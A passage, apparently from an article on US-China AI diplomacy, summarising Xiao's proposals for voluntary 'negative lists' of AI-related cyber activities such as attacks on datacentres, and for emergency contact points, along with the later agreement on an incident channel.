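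Xiao goes further towards limiting sabotage itself. The article proposes that the two governments identify kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI. If those lists covered attacks on datacentres, they would be a partial version of Mazarr's promise. Xiao blames both governments for the slow progress, because Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a threat and Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks. Xiao also suggested starting with emergency contact points, and less than a month later the two governments agreed to open their incident channel. They have not announced any negative lists.
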